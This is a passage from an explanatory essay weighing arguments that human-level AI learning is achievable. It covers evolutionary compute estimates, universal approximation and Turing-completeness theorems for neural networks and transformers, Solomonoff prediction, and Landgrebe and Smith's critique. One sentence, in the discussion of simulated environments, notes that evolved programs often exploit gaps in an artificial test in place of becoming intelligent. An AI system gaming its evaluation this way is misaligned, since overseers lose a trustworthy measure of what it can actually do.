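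Other functions, such as parity functions, are not evolvable in this sense, although a learner that sees individual examples can learn them. Such a learner can look at a particular mistake and work out what went wrong, but selection responds only to an organism's overall success. Vitaly Feldman made this difference exact by proving that evolution in Valiant's model is equivalent to a restricted kind of learning from statistics, in which the learner proposes a guess and finds out only roughly how well it correlates with the right answers. Kanade (2011) summarises the theorem in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*.

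This restriction excludes some quite simple rules, such as those a single neural network unit can compute by responding only when its total input passes a threshold. Ordinary learning methods can learn such rules from examples, whatever the frequency of each combination of inputs. Feldman showed that no evolutionary procedure in Valiant's model can do this for every possible set of frequencies.

### From evolution to engineers

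Valiant's model of evolution gives some mathematical support to the idea that people can find whatever evolution could. He proves that every evolvable class of functions is also learnable from examples with polynomial resources, because a computer can run the same procedure. So if a human-level learner were an evolvable target in his sense, a computer could find one too.

However, the theorem has limited bearing on AI. A computer running the same procedure needs examples of the right behaviour or some other way to score its attempts. Animals were scored by whether they survived, and engineers would have to supply an equivalent. Polynomial resources can also be far more than anyone has. And Valiant suggests that evolution from worms to people went through a series of stages, rather than towards a single target. Each stage had its own target, which had become evolvable through a "serendipitous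 combination" of the environment and what had evolved earlier. His model excludes luck within a stage but allows it in how the stages followed one another.

*What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides for a talk by Shulman, gives a less formal version of the inference. He reasons that if evolution can produce a feature, that sets an upper bound on how hard the feature is to produce, and a search guided by intelligence should need much less effort than that bound. Evolution had larger populations and far more time, but could only explore small improvements at random, whereas people have theories and foresight. He gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution and relatively easy for modern civilisations.

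These examples show that engineers can do some things evolution can't. The argument depends on the less obvious converse, that engineers can do whatever evolution can. Nobody has built a machine the size of a mosquito that feeds itself, navigates and reproduces. Shulman allows that the speed-up from intelligent search may vary by problem, and for some problems there may so far be none. Engineers have done better when they could isolate one function, such as staying in the air, and achieve it by other means. If learning is a function of this sort, evolution's success is encouraging. If it depends on countless small adjustments, as a mosquito's way of life does, evolution's long trial and error may have outweighed its lack of foresight.

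### Peaks that evolution cannot reach

Biologists often picture evolution as climbing a fitness landscape, in which every possible genotype has a height equal to its fitness. A peak is a genotype fitter than all those one mutation away. In the simplest landscapes, each mutation has the same effect whatever other genes the organism has, so any order of beneficial mutations leads to the top. Rugged landscapes have many peaks, and biologists have worried since the 1930s that a population might get stuck on a low one.

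Artem Kaznatcheev raised the opposite worry, that a population might never reach any peak. Suppose that three genes can each be off (0) or on (1), that fitness rises along the sequence 000, 001, 011, 111, 110, and that the other three genotypes are less fit than all of these. The last genotype differs from the first in only two genes, but the only uphill route between them takes four mutations, because the third gene has to switch on and then off again. The longest route of this kind takes 7 mutations with four genes, 13 with five and 26 with six. Its length roughly doubles with each extra gene, so with 120 genes it takes more than 10<sup>35</sup> mutations.

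This toy landscape is contrived, but similar things can happen in the NK model, a standard model in biology. In this model, fitness is a sum of contributions, one per gene, and each contribution depends on the gene's own state and the states of *K* others. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that even with *K* = 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill route is exponentially long. He also showed that if, as most computer scientists believe, some problems of finding a local optimum are intractable, then no evolutionary process of any kind can quickly reach a peak on all such landscapes. In a 2019 paper, he described a landscape with 120 genes. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, say that reaching its peak would take longer than the time since the Big Bang.

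These are worst cases, and evolution is faster in some others. Whether a mutation helps or harms an organism may depend on its other genes. Kaznatcheev and two colleagues proved in *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) that if these interactions between genes form a tree, with no closed loops, evolution always reaches a peak in a small number of moves. Srivastava and colleagues consider the speed of adaptation on such landscapes underexplored, so it is unclear which case is typical of living things.

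These results refute the assumption that selection will find a fitness peak within a few billion years, but the argument from evolution requires only that evolution reached human brains, which need not be at a peak. A population on an endless uphill path keeps improving, and Kaznatcheev and his colleagues think that such landscapes could explain open-ended evolution. The results may even help the argument from problem difficulty. If evolution can easily fail to find a solution, then its success with intelligence, assuming it was not a fluke, suggests that the path to intelligence was one of the easier ones.

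The argument from evolutionary algorithms is weaker. Programmers who evolve an AI copy evolution's method of search, but their simulation rewards different traits and their programs mutate in different ways. The path to intelligence might therefore be exponentially long in their simulation even if it was short on Earth.

The argument also depends on what evolution had to find. Some theories of the mind hold that people make good decisions with little computation because they have well-adapted shortcuts or specialised modules. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that such theories move the hard computation from the thinker to evolution, because no algorithm can reliably select the right shortcuts with polynomial resources. Selecting a general-purpose problem solver is tractable, but the solver then has to do the hard computation itself. The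 proofs concern a process that has to succeed in every environment, whereas evolution had to succeed in only one. Still, they suggest that a general learner may be easier to find than a large collection of specialised shortcuts.

### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom estimate what it would take to repeat evolution by simulating every nervous system involved. They start with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because engineers already have computers and don't need to reinvent the cell. This leaves out most organisms, since the world has about 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar organisms but only about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, insects would have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup>.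 Early humans hardly affect the total, because fewer than 10<sup>7</sup> people with fewer than 10<sup>11</sup> neurons each would have fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons altogether.

The remaining inputs are the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron and the speed of the replay. Fitting a billion years into one year means running the simulation 10<sup>9</sup> times faster than real time. The required rate is 10<sup>25</sup> × the FLOP/s per neuron × 10<sup>9</sup>. Multiplying this rate by the roughly 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds in a year gives the totals in the last column. A slower replay would need a lower rate but the same total number of operations.

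| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate for a one-year replay (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse model of whole groups of neurons | 1 | 10<sup>34</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Extremely simple neuron | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>40</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Neuron modelled in many separate parts | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>44</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

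Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. Their upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. They say that coarse models need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than an extremely simple neuron model, which needs 1,000 FLOP/s. Coarse models therefore need at least 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which makes the lower figure 10<sup>34</sup>. Dividing by 1,000 twice would give 10<sup>31</sup>, but the paper does not show the working.

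The correction strengthens their conclusion. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer performed 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. At that pace, supercomputers would take about a century to reach 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP/s and about 120 years to reach 10<sup>34</sup>.

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her evolution anchor is the total computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries. She took the typical ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, a worm with a few hundred neurons, and assumed it performed 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s. Multiplying this by 10<sup>21</sup> such animals alive at any time and about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds gives a total of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

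This estimate is close to the corrected low total of 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations multiply a huge number of tiny animals by a neuron model that takes very little compute. If simulating a neuron requires an electrically realistic model, both estimates are too low by a factor of ten thousand or more.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the company xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train its Grok 4 model in 2025, then the largest known training run. Cotra's figure of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is 200 trillion times as large. Newer models may have used more than Grok 4, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Running at their rated speed for a hundred days, 100,000 B200 chips would perform about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. They would need about eight trillion years to reach 10<sup>41</sup>.

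### Why the estimate may be too high or too low

An engineer trying to produce intelligence could presumably do it with less waste than evolution, which had no such aim. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before its ability to learn has helped it. Much selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck where a person would notice the problem and change what was being selected for. An engineer might also not need to simulate whole lives, because a short test could show how capable a program is.

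Nobody knows how much compute this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10<sup>36</sup>, which is still infeasible. Cutting it by 25 leaves 10<sup>16</sup>, which one B200 could perform in about three seconds. That largest saving is hard to believe, because if evolving a mind took so little compute, somebody would probably have done it by accident. The range is so wide that the estimate hardly constrains how much compute would be needed.

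The estimate could also be too low, because it counts the animals' nervous systems but not their bodies or surroundings. A programmer would have to simulate a physically realistic world too, and simulating every particle in it would be infeasible. Robots could use the real world instead, but the process could then run no faster than real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think that repeating the important steps might take millions of years.

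They doubt that the simulated world has to be so realistic. A world designed to reward reasoning might produce intelligence faster than a copy of our ancestors' world. This is plausible, but somebody would have to design a world in which only general intelligence succeeds, and the argument from evolutionary algorithms was meant to avoid the need for such ingenuity. Programs can often exploit gaps in an artificial test, and then the search selects for exploiting those gaps instead of for intelligence.

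The estimate could also be too low because intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. If it evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets with life, one replay of evolution would probably fail, and engineers would have to run very many.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that evolution and AI developers use computation so differently that the amount evolution used is almost no guide to how much developers will need. Developers need less as they discover better methods. In the lock example, knowing how many random flips it took to open the door does little to help predict how many an expert will need after looking inside.

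Cotra gave the evolution anchor a tenth of the weight in her forecast, alongside anchors based on the human brain, the genome and a human lifetime, and regarded it as closer to an upper bound than a best guess. Yudkowsky's objection is much less damaging to an upper bound, because better methods can only reduce the compute needed. But 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is an upper bound only if little compute is needed to simulate the environment and to model each neuron well enough, and if evolution was not unusually lucky.

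Even if correct, an upper bound that high would be of little use for forecasting, because it is compatible with human-level AI arriving next year or in two centuries. Shulman and Bostrom similarly write that, without an estimate of how much computation a clever search would save, a defender of the argument has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty, and therefore on the ingenuity of engineers.

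## The argument from universality theorems

A function is a rule that assigns an output to every input. If some function describes how a person responds to what happens to them, then some neural network computes that function or approximates it as closely as anyone likes. In *Universal Approximation*, a set of university lecture notes, Sutherland (2025) gives the extreme example that some network can approximate the next bit in the response of "a very smart human" to any text of up to 128,000 bytes.

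The argument can allow for people answering the same question differently at different times. The input can include everything the person has experienced so far, and the output can be a probability for each possible response. Learning is then how the output changes as the experience grows, so one fixed function can describe a learner. Landgrebe and Smith deny that any fixed function describes a person.

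Three kinds of universality are relevant to the argument. A family of functions is a universal approximator if, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain, some member of the family comes as close to it as desired. A machine is computationally universal if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A predictor is universal if it learns to predict any sequence that a computer program could generate.

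In *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?* (2024), López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente treat the universality theorems about approximation and computation as reasons to think broadly capable AI is possible. They reason that if human thought is algorithmic, a universal machine can carry it out, and that neural networks can model the complex relationships involved. They add that the approximation theorem is not directly about whether a network could generalise as people do.

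### The approximation theorem

George Cybenko proved the best-known version in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar result the same year. Cybenko's theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose units pass their weighted sums through a sigmoid activation function σ, an S-shaped curve that approaches 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones.

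Let *g* be a continuous function of *n* inputs, each between 0 and 1, and let ε be any positive number. Then for some number of units *N* and some choice of weights, the network

*f*(*x*) = *a*<sub>1</sub>σ(*w*<sub>1</sub>·*x* + *b*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *a*<sub>*N*</sub>σ(*w*<sub>*N*</sub>·*x* + *b*<sub>*N*</sub>)

differs from *g*(*x*) by less than ε for every input *x*. In each term, *w*·*x* is the weighted sum of the inputs, *b* shifts the point at which the unit switches on, and *a* is the unit's weight in the output. *N* is finite, but the theorem sets no limit on how large it may be.

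In 1993, Moshe Leshno and three colleagues showed that the activation function doesn't need an S shape. Any continuous function works unless it is a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding units doesn't raise the degree of the output. If each unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs, for example, the output never has a degree above 2, however many units the network has. Hutter's *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* traces the first result of this type to L. Schwartz in 1944, long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

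The domain has to be bounded because a finite network of sigmoids levels off for large inputs, whereas a function such as *x*² keeps growing. The continuity requirement matters less. Sutherland considers a yes-or-no rule that switches at a threshold. A continuous function can replace the sudden switch with a steep ramp, which gives wrong answers only for inputs on the ramp. Making the ramp steeper can make those inputs arbitrarily rare.

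### Building a curve from steps

With a single input, the proof is short enough to give in full:

1. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 at points *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and so on, close enough together that *g* changes by less than ε within each piece. This is always possible for a continuous function on a closed interval.
2. Draw a staircase that starts at height *g*(0) and jumps at each cut by the amount *g* has changed since the previous cut. Just after the cut *b*<sub>*i*</sub>, its height is *g*(*b*<sub>*i*</sub>), so the staircase is always within ε of *g*.
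3. Use one hidden unit for each jump. If *k* is large, σ(*k*(*x* − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)) is almost 0 to the left of the cut and almost 1 to the right. With *k* = 10,000, it goes from 0.00005 to 0.99995 within a thousandth on either side. The unit's output weight is the size of the jump.
4. Very near a cut, one unit is only partly on, so the output lies between two neighbouring stairs, both within 2ε of *g*. The small errors from all the other units shrink as *k* grows. Since ε can be as small as anyone likes, so can the total error.

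For example, 100 stairs of equal width can approximate *x*² to within 0.01 between 0 and 1 if each stair is set halfway between the lowest and highest values of *x*² on its piece of the interval. The error is largest on the steepest piece, from 0.99 to 1, where *x*² rises from 0.9801 to 1 and a stair at 0.99005 is off by at most 0.00995. Fifty stairs are enough for the same accuracy if their widths vary so that each covers a rise of 0.02. The stairs near 0 can be wide because *x*² is nearly flat there.

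Hutter uses ridge functions, which vary in only one direction, like a sheet of corrugated iron, to extend the proof to many inputs. Sums of ridge functions can approximate any continuous function, and steps can approximate each ridge function the same way they approximate *x*².

### How size grows with the number of inputs

With ten inputs, cutting each one into 100 pieces produces 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, cells. An arbitrary function can have a different height in each. Storing one byte per cell would fill the memory of more than 500 million B200 chips. For a photograph with a million pixels, the number of possible pictures has about 300,000 digits, even if each pixel is only light or dark.

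Sutherland points out that approximating arbitrary continuous functions requires this exponential growth, so it is not a weakness of the proof. Smoother functions need fewer units. Hutter considers functions of *n* inputs whose first *m* derivatives are bounded. If the weights have to change gradually as the target changes, the smallest error that *r* units can guarantee is proportional to *r*<sup>−*m*/*n*</sup>. Apart from a constant factor, an error of 0.01 with ten inputs takes 10<sup>20</sup> units if *m* is 1, 10,000 if *m* is 5 and 100 if *m* is 10.

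Human behaviour is probably not smooth in this sense, since adding "not" to an instruction can reverse the right response. The approximation theorem therefore shows that some network could represent a human learner, if a suitable function describes one, but it doesn't show that the network could be a practical size. That would require the function to have some structure that a network can exploit.

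### Structure that keeps networks small

In 1993, Andrew Barron identified a large class of functions for which the number of units need not grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Most functions of practical interest are mixtures of waves with different frequencies and directions, and Barron's class contains those in which the high frequencies are weak enough. For these, *r* units can achieve a typical error of at most *C*/√*r*, where *C* depends on how strong the high frequencies are. If *C* is 1, 10,000 units are enough for an error of 0.01, whether there are ten inputs or ten thousand.

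The reason is similar to why opinion polls work. Each wave varies in only one direction, so sigmoid units can build it easily. The function is an average of a huge number of such pieces, and a random sample of *r* pieces estimates that average with an error proportional to 1/√*r*. A poll's error depends on how many people answer it and hardly at all on the size of the country. Hutter adds that one can build such a network one unit at a time, without changing the weights of earlier units.

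Barron also showed that networks, which adjust their building blocks, have an advantage over methods that fix the blocks in advance and adjust only their output weights. With ten inputs, such a method may need 10<sup>20</sup> blocks to reach the same error. But the bound for networks applies to the average error over inputs, not the worst error, and for some functions *C* grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

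Depth helps in a different way, because later layers can reuse what earlier layers compute. For example, two units of a common type called ReLU, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can exactly compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of an interval and falls back to 0 over the second. Its graph looks like a single sawtooth, and each further layer that applies the same function to the previous output doubles the number of teeth. After 20 layers, 40 units have produced about half a million teeth. A network with one hidden layer gains at most one bend per unit, so it would need about a million units. Matus Telgarsky used functions of this kind in 2016 to prove that shallow networks must be exponentially larger to match some deep ones.

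Dmitry Yarotsky showed that a few of the same sawtooth functions can approximate *x*² closely. The approximation starts with *x* and subtracts a quarter of the first sawtooth, a sixteenth of the second, and so on. With nine sawtooths the error is below a millionth, while a staircase with equal steps would need a million steps to be that accurate.

Deep networks also suit functions whose parts each depend on only a few inputs. For example, a function that combines ten inputs two at a time has nine parts. A grid of 100 by 100 cells for each part makes 90,000 cells in total, while a single grid over all ten inputs would have 10<sup>20</sup>. The number needed is somewhat higher than 90,000 because errors in one part affect the next. Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Tomaso Poggio, who proved results of this kind, think many natural tasks have this structure.

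A more general result, which Sutherland notes, is that if a computer can work out a yes-or-no function in *T* steps, a network of size proportional to *T*² can compute it. A fairly small network can therefore implement a learner that takes few steps to simulate. If Carlsmith is right that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is probably enough for what a brain does, a network that does human-level learning need not be impossibly large. This argument is the best reason to think such a network could be of practical size, but it depends on Carlsmith's estimate and hardly at all on the approximation theorem.

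### Networks as computers

The approximation theorem assumes a fixed number of inputs, whereas a learner's experience keeps growing. A recurrent network can handle growing input because it feeds its outputs back in as inputs at the next step and can run for as long as necessary. McCulloch and Pitts had thought that their nets needed a tape to match a Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that a finite network can match one without a tape if its weights are fractions and its units store numbers exactly. One such network, with about 1,000 units, can run any program.

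The trick is to store the tape in the digits of a number. Two stacks, piles of symbols in which only the top one is accessible, can replace a tape. One stack contains the symbols to the left of the head and the other contains the rest, and moving the head transfers a symbol between them. Write the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1, so that the stack 1, 0, 1 becomes *q* = 0.313. A network can then handle the stack as follows:

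- To add a symbol, divide *q* by 10 and add 0.1 or 0.3.
- To read the top symbol, calculate 10*q* − 2, then replace any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1.
- To remove the top symbol, multiply *q* by 10 and subtract the first digit.

Each operation is a weighted sum with limits on its result, which is just what a unit computes.

But every extra symbol on the tape needs an extra digit, and the 8-bit numbers common on AI chips have only 256 possible values. A network with a fixed number of units and finite precision has finitely many states, so it can't do everything a Turing machine can. The same is true of a laptop, and in effect of a brain, because noise limits the brain's precision. People and laptops can both use external storage when they run out of memory, so this limit is hardly an objection to the argument.

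Infinite precision, on the other hand, would give a network more power than any Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog computation via neural networks*, showed that recurrent networks whose weights can be any real number have unbounded computational power if they are given exponential time. A weight with infinitely many digits can contain the answers to questions that no Turing machine can settle. Nobody could set a weight that exactly, so the result doesn't apply to machines that people could build.

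### Transformers and written-out steps

The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a mechanism called attention takes a weighted average of information from other positions. Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved in 2020 that transformers can approximate any continuous function that maps one fixed-length sequence to another. The number of layers in their construction grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

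A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations in succession before it produces a token. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because the transformer can read what it has already written. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) summarise earlier proofs that transformers can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve if they write no intermediate steps, but can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time if they write polynomially many.

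Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning computationally universal, by having a transformer simulate a Turing machine and write one token for each step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved, so the tokens together serve as the tape. To produce the next token, the network uses attention over the earlier ones to compute where the head is now and find the last symbol written there. But the proof used numbers whose precision grows with the length of the computation, and an idealised form of attention that considers only the highest-scoring positions.

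Recent work has replaced these assumptions with more realistic ones. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) gave what they describe as the first proof of Turing-completeness for transformers with softmax attention, which real transformers use and which gives some weight to every position. Their network imitates a machine that works by counting, because averaging makes counting easy. They also showed that an idealised training procedure, given all examples up to some sufficient length, would find a network that works for every length, though gradient descent may not.

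Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that simulating a Turing machine by counting can take exponentially many steps. Their construction takes a number of steps proportional to the machine's and tolerates rounding. A common 16-bit format is precise enough for up to about 10<sup>38</sup> tokens. But the network's depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps requires only a slightly larger network.

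They tested this on Sudoku by training small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure. Models that wrote out every step failed once the text became too long, but models that periodically replaced their working with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Larger models handled long texts better, while going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This suggests low precision matters less in practice than the earlier proofs implied, at least on one well-defined task.

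These constructions still let some resource grow with the problem. In Li and Wang's proof, the network's weights and precision stay fixed, but its context window, the text it can take in at once, grows with the memory the computation needs. Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that such results describe a family of ever larger models. A deployed system has one model with one window, so what it can compute depends on what happens to text that no longer fits.

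| Treatment of long texts | Memory available for computation |
|---|---|
| Replace earlier text with a summary | A fixed amount |
| Slide the window along the text and add new tokens at the end | An amount proportional to the input |
| Read from and write to an external memory | Unlimited |

A system limited to summaries of bounded size cannot check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical. Such summaries still succeed on Sudoku because they can hold all the information needed to solve the puzzle.

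In September 2026, Qiao, Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They proved that no single transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length, even if it writes out its steps. With infinite precision, changing one of *n* tokens still changes the output of a transformer with *L* layers by at most a constant times (ln *n*)<sup>*L*−1</sup>/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Changing one digit of a sum changes the answer, so in a long enough sum the network can't score the right answer above the wrong ones by any fixed margin. But they also proved that an agent, here meaning transformers combined with a memory and simple tools, can simulate any Turing machine.

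The negative results are not a serious obstacle to human-level learning, because such learning doesn't require arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length, and people often learn with the help of notes. The positive results give only weak support to the claim that human-level learning can be built, because, as Cui and colleagues observe, a system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever its transformer does.

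*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) shows especially clearly how little universality guarantees. It proves that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt and an unbounded context window. If human-level learning is computable, some prompt would therefore turn this transformer into a human-level learner. But the prompt would have to contain the learner's program, which nobody knows how to write.

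### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that does not need anyone to supply the right program, because it uses all of them. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits. A universal computer runs a program chosen by coin tosses, so a particular program of *l* bits has probability 2<sup>−*l*</sup>. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that the computer's output begins with the string *x*. After *x*, the predictor assigns probability *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*) to the next bit being 1.

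In effect, the predictor discards every program whose output doesn't match the data and averages the predictions of the rest, giving more weight to shorter ones. This preference for short programs is its inductive bias. For example, after 0101010101, a program that prints 01 for ever counts for more than a longer program that prints 01 five times and then only zeros.

The predictor's total error has a limit. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence. That program always agrees with the data, so the predictor never gives the true sequence as a whole a probability below 2<sup>−1,000</sup>. This probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor gives to each successive bit, so it at least halves whenever the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less. That can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is.

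Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sequences that involve chance. If a program of *K* bits calculates the true probability of each next bit, the expected sum of the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones is at most (*K* ln 2)/2. For *K* = 1,000, the bound is about 347, even over an infinite sequence. Switching from one universal computer to another changes *K* by at most a constant.

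This result is closer to human-level learning than the other two kinds of universality, because it concerns how much experience a learner needs. It shows that learning from limited data with no built-in knowledge of the world is mathematically possible if the world follows a fairly short program and computation is unlimited.

No computer can run the predictor, however. Finding out which programs agree with the data requires determining whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print its next bit, and Turing proved that no general method can do this. Running every program for longer and longer gives better and better approximations to *M*(*x*), but no way to tell how good they are.

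No computable predictor can be universal either. For any such predictor, a short extra program can generate a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one to which the predictor assigns the higher probability. The sequence is computable, and the predictor is wrong every time. If brains are computable, this also applies to people, although the sequence a brain would always mispredict could be about as complex as the brain. Human-level learning therefore falls short of universal prediction, so engineers don't need to achieve universal prediction to match it.

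Li and Wang suggest that a transformer of fixed size could in principle achieve a form of general reasoning by running Leonid Levin's universal search. This method runs all programs side by side and gives each one a share of the time proportional to 2<sup>−*l*</sup>, where *l* is its length in bits. It solves any problem with checkable answers as fast as the best program, apart from a constant factor. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the factor is about 10<sup>301</sup>. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente likewise regard AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent based on Solomonoff's predictor, as intractable.

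### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, who proposed the stronger version of the Church–Turing thesis, also claims in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. In his view, a mind that seems beyond us could only be faster or have more memory, and people can make up the difference with computers, notebooks and time.

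Deutsch's argument relies on computational universality. If an alien's thinking is a computation, a person with enough paper could carry out the same steps. But the person may not understand the thought by doing so, as Searle's man with the rulebook illustrates. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that people could also understand the alien's explanation. The range of things that science has explained makes this plausible, but science could have explained much the same range if human understanding were very broad yet limited. No theorem settles the question, partly because nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to prove one.

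If Deutsch is right, a machine that could explain everything people can would have the same limits of understanding as people. He thinks such a machine must be possible because a universal computer can simulate a brain. But he thinks a universal computer would still need the right program to create explanations, and he argues that writing one will require a philosophical breakthrough about how people create them. His view therefore supports the claim that human-level learning is computable, but leaves it doubtful whether engineers will soon find out how to program it.

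### Polynomials, tables and other universal families

Many methods less impressive than neural networks also have the approximation property. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. Sutherland remarks that decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are universal too, although people seldom say they can do everything. Lookup tables also qualify if their cells are small enough. The staircase for *x*² is a lookup table with 100 entries.

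Even a single unit is universal if its activation function is strange enough. Hutter describes a function that joins together all polynomials with rational coefficients, one after another along the number line. A single unit can then approximate any continuous function of one input by shifting to the correct part of the line. But gradient descent would be hopeless, because similar functions can be very far apart on the line, and gradually adjusting the shift would mean passing through a long series of unrelated functions.

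Computational universality is common as well. In John Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. A large enough grid can carry out any computation, but nobody takes this as a reason to expect human-level learning from it.

Universality therefore can't explain why engineers build AI from neural networks instead of polynomials or tables. A polynomial of degree 10 in 100 variables has about 47 trillion coefficients, and polynomials of high degree can swing wildly between the points they fit. A complete table for Sutherland's very smart human would need a row for each of about 10<sup>308,000</sup> possible texts, and filling in some rows wouldn't help fill in the others. Barron's result shows that networks can be smaller than some alternatives for certain functions, but that is an advantage in efficiency rather than universality.

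A modest network can fit a very large dataset. Hutter calculates that 1,080 hidden units are enough to sort ImageNet's 14 million images into 21,000 categories without a mistake, provided the images meet some mild conditions. The calculation depends on the number of images, pixels and categories but not on what the images show, so 1,080 units would also be enough if the categories were assigned at random. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that, averaged over all possible ways of assigning categories, no learner classifies new images better than any other. To do better on real photographs, a network must have an inductive bias that suits them, and universality does not provide one.

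## Whether an adequate model of a brain can be obtained

Chalmers's argument assumes that people will be able to emulate a brain, and the argument from universality theorems assumes that some fixed function describes a learner. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject both assumptions in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), which they have since defended against critics. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they call themselves strict materialists, so they don't claim that thought needs anything non-physical. A computer runs algorithms, an algorithm implements a mathematical model, and in their view nobody can obtain a good enough model of a human mind, so faster hardware would make no difference. If they are right, human-level learning is physically possible, because brains do it, but engineers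 will never find a program that does it.

### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast "logic systems", whose behaviour can be described by explicit equations, with complex systems, which include all organisms. The philosopher Simon (2023), reviewing their book, lists the seven properties it ascribes to complex systems. Their parts and boundaries change over time. Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, several physical forces act at once, and the line between system and surroundings keeps shifting. A supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium. Small differences in their starting state can grow into large ones. They are also non-ergodic, and much of the argument depends on this property.

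Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work, because intoxication and brain disease disturb only some of its processes and still do great damage. These examples show that some disturbances are very harmful, but others are much less so. For example, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a young child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children still learn to talk and go to school.

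### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. For a quantity *X* that changes over time, this means that

(1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* grows,

where the left side is the average over time in a single case and E[*X*] is the average over all cases. Rolling dice is ergodic. One die rolled a million times averages about 3.5, and so do a million dice rolled once each. But suppose that each of many people picks either a two-headed or a two-tailed coin at random and keeps tossing it. On any given toss, about half of them see heads, yet each person sees only heads or only tails for ever. That process is non-ergodic.

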